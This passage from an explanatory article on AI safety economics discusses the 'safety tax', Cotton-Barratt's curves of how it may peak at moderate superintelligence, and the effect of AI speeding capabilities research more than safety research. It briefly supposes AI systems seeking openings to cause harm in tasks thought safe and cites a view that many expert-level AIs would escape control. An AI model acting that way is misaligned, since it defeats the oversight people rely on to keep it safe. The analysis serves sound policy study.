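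*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* applies similar reasoning to ordinary work, proposing to reserve expensive, very safe AI agents for the fewer than 1 percent of tasks that could lead to a catastrophe. By the same arithmetic as for best-of-N, if 1 percent of tasks need an agent that costs ten times as much, the average tax is 9 percent, and even an agent that costs 50 times as much raises it only to 49 percent. The weak point is deciding which tasks belong in the 1 percent, because a system looking for an opportunity to do harm may find one in a task that nobody thought was dangerous.

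### How the tax changes as AI becomes more capable

So far T has been a single number, but Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, treats it as a curve. The curve shows how much people must have invested in safety at each level of capability to keep the technology safe, as a percentage of what they have invested in capability. This safety tax is broader than the cost of intent alignment, but the curve could describe that cost too.

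Some problems have a lasting solution, such as building with materials that don't burn, and the tax falls once somebody finds that solution. Others, such as computer security, keep producing new dangers and need continuing work. Most technologies have both kinds of problem. A weak technology needs little safety work, and a mature one no longer needs new research, so Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to peak in between. He thinks the height of the peak matters most for coordination, followed by how suddenly it arrives, how long it lasts and where the tax settles afterwards.

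Christiano's test for growing costs concerns only the long run, so an alignment method could pass it and still fail at a critical stage before then. Suppose the tax is 2 percent for AI systems about as capable as people, 60 percent for systems somewhat more capable, and 5 percent for systems far more capable. Developers who will accept a tax of up to 20 percent would pay it at the first and last stages but not at the middle one. For the middle stage, they would need an agreement that lasted until research had brought the tax back below 20 percent, rather than a permanent willingness to pay 60 percent.

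*AI safety tax dynamics* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) places the peak of the safety tax at mild to moderate superintelligence. Systems about as capable as people would struggle to build an independent base of power or run a secret AI project large enough to lead the field. By the time AI is vastly superhuman, slightly weaker systems will probably have worked out much of the theory of alignment. In between, AI may speed up capabilities research much more than safety research, because progress in capability is easier to measure.

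This imbalance could raise the tax even as safety research becomes cheaper. Suppose $100 of capabilities research needs $10 of safety research to keep it safe, and AI then makes capabilities researchers ten times as productive and safety researchers twice as productive. The same $100 now buys ten times as much capability, which needs ten times as much safety work. That work would have cost $100 before and now costs $50, so the tax has risen from 10 to 50 percent. If the two speed-ups were swapped, the tax would fall to 2 percent. Using AI to speed up safety research more than capabilities research can therefore lower the tax even without a better alignment method.

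Cotton-Barratt says he isn't very confident about where the peak lies, and critics have questioned both ends of his curve. A commenter on Mowshowitz's article argued that millions of AI systems as able as the best human experts would escape control no matter how closely people regulated them. That would put the peak earlier, in the middle of the long period that Plan A relies on. Will Aldred, replying to Cotton-Barratt, gave only a 30 or 40 percent chance that superintelligent systems would be good at philosophical questions without special effort, even if they were intent-aligned. Cotton-Barratt answered that a weaker skill would be enough to design safe successors, namely reasoning well about questions that have factual answers but that nobody can yet test.

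If his curve is roughly right, the two routes need effort at different times. He would continue safety work on the first human-level systems, since nobody can do it later, but he also wants more political work now to prepare for high taxes later. Better AI might make agreements easier to negotiate and check, but governments can't count on it arriving before the peak. If an inspection system takes five years to negotiate and build, they have to start five years before the peak, when the tax may still be low and the inspections may seem unnecessary.
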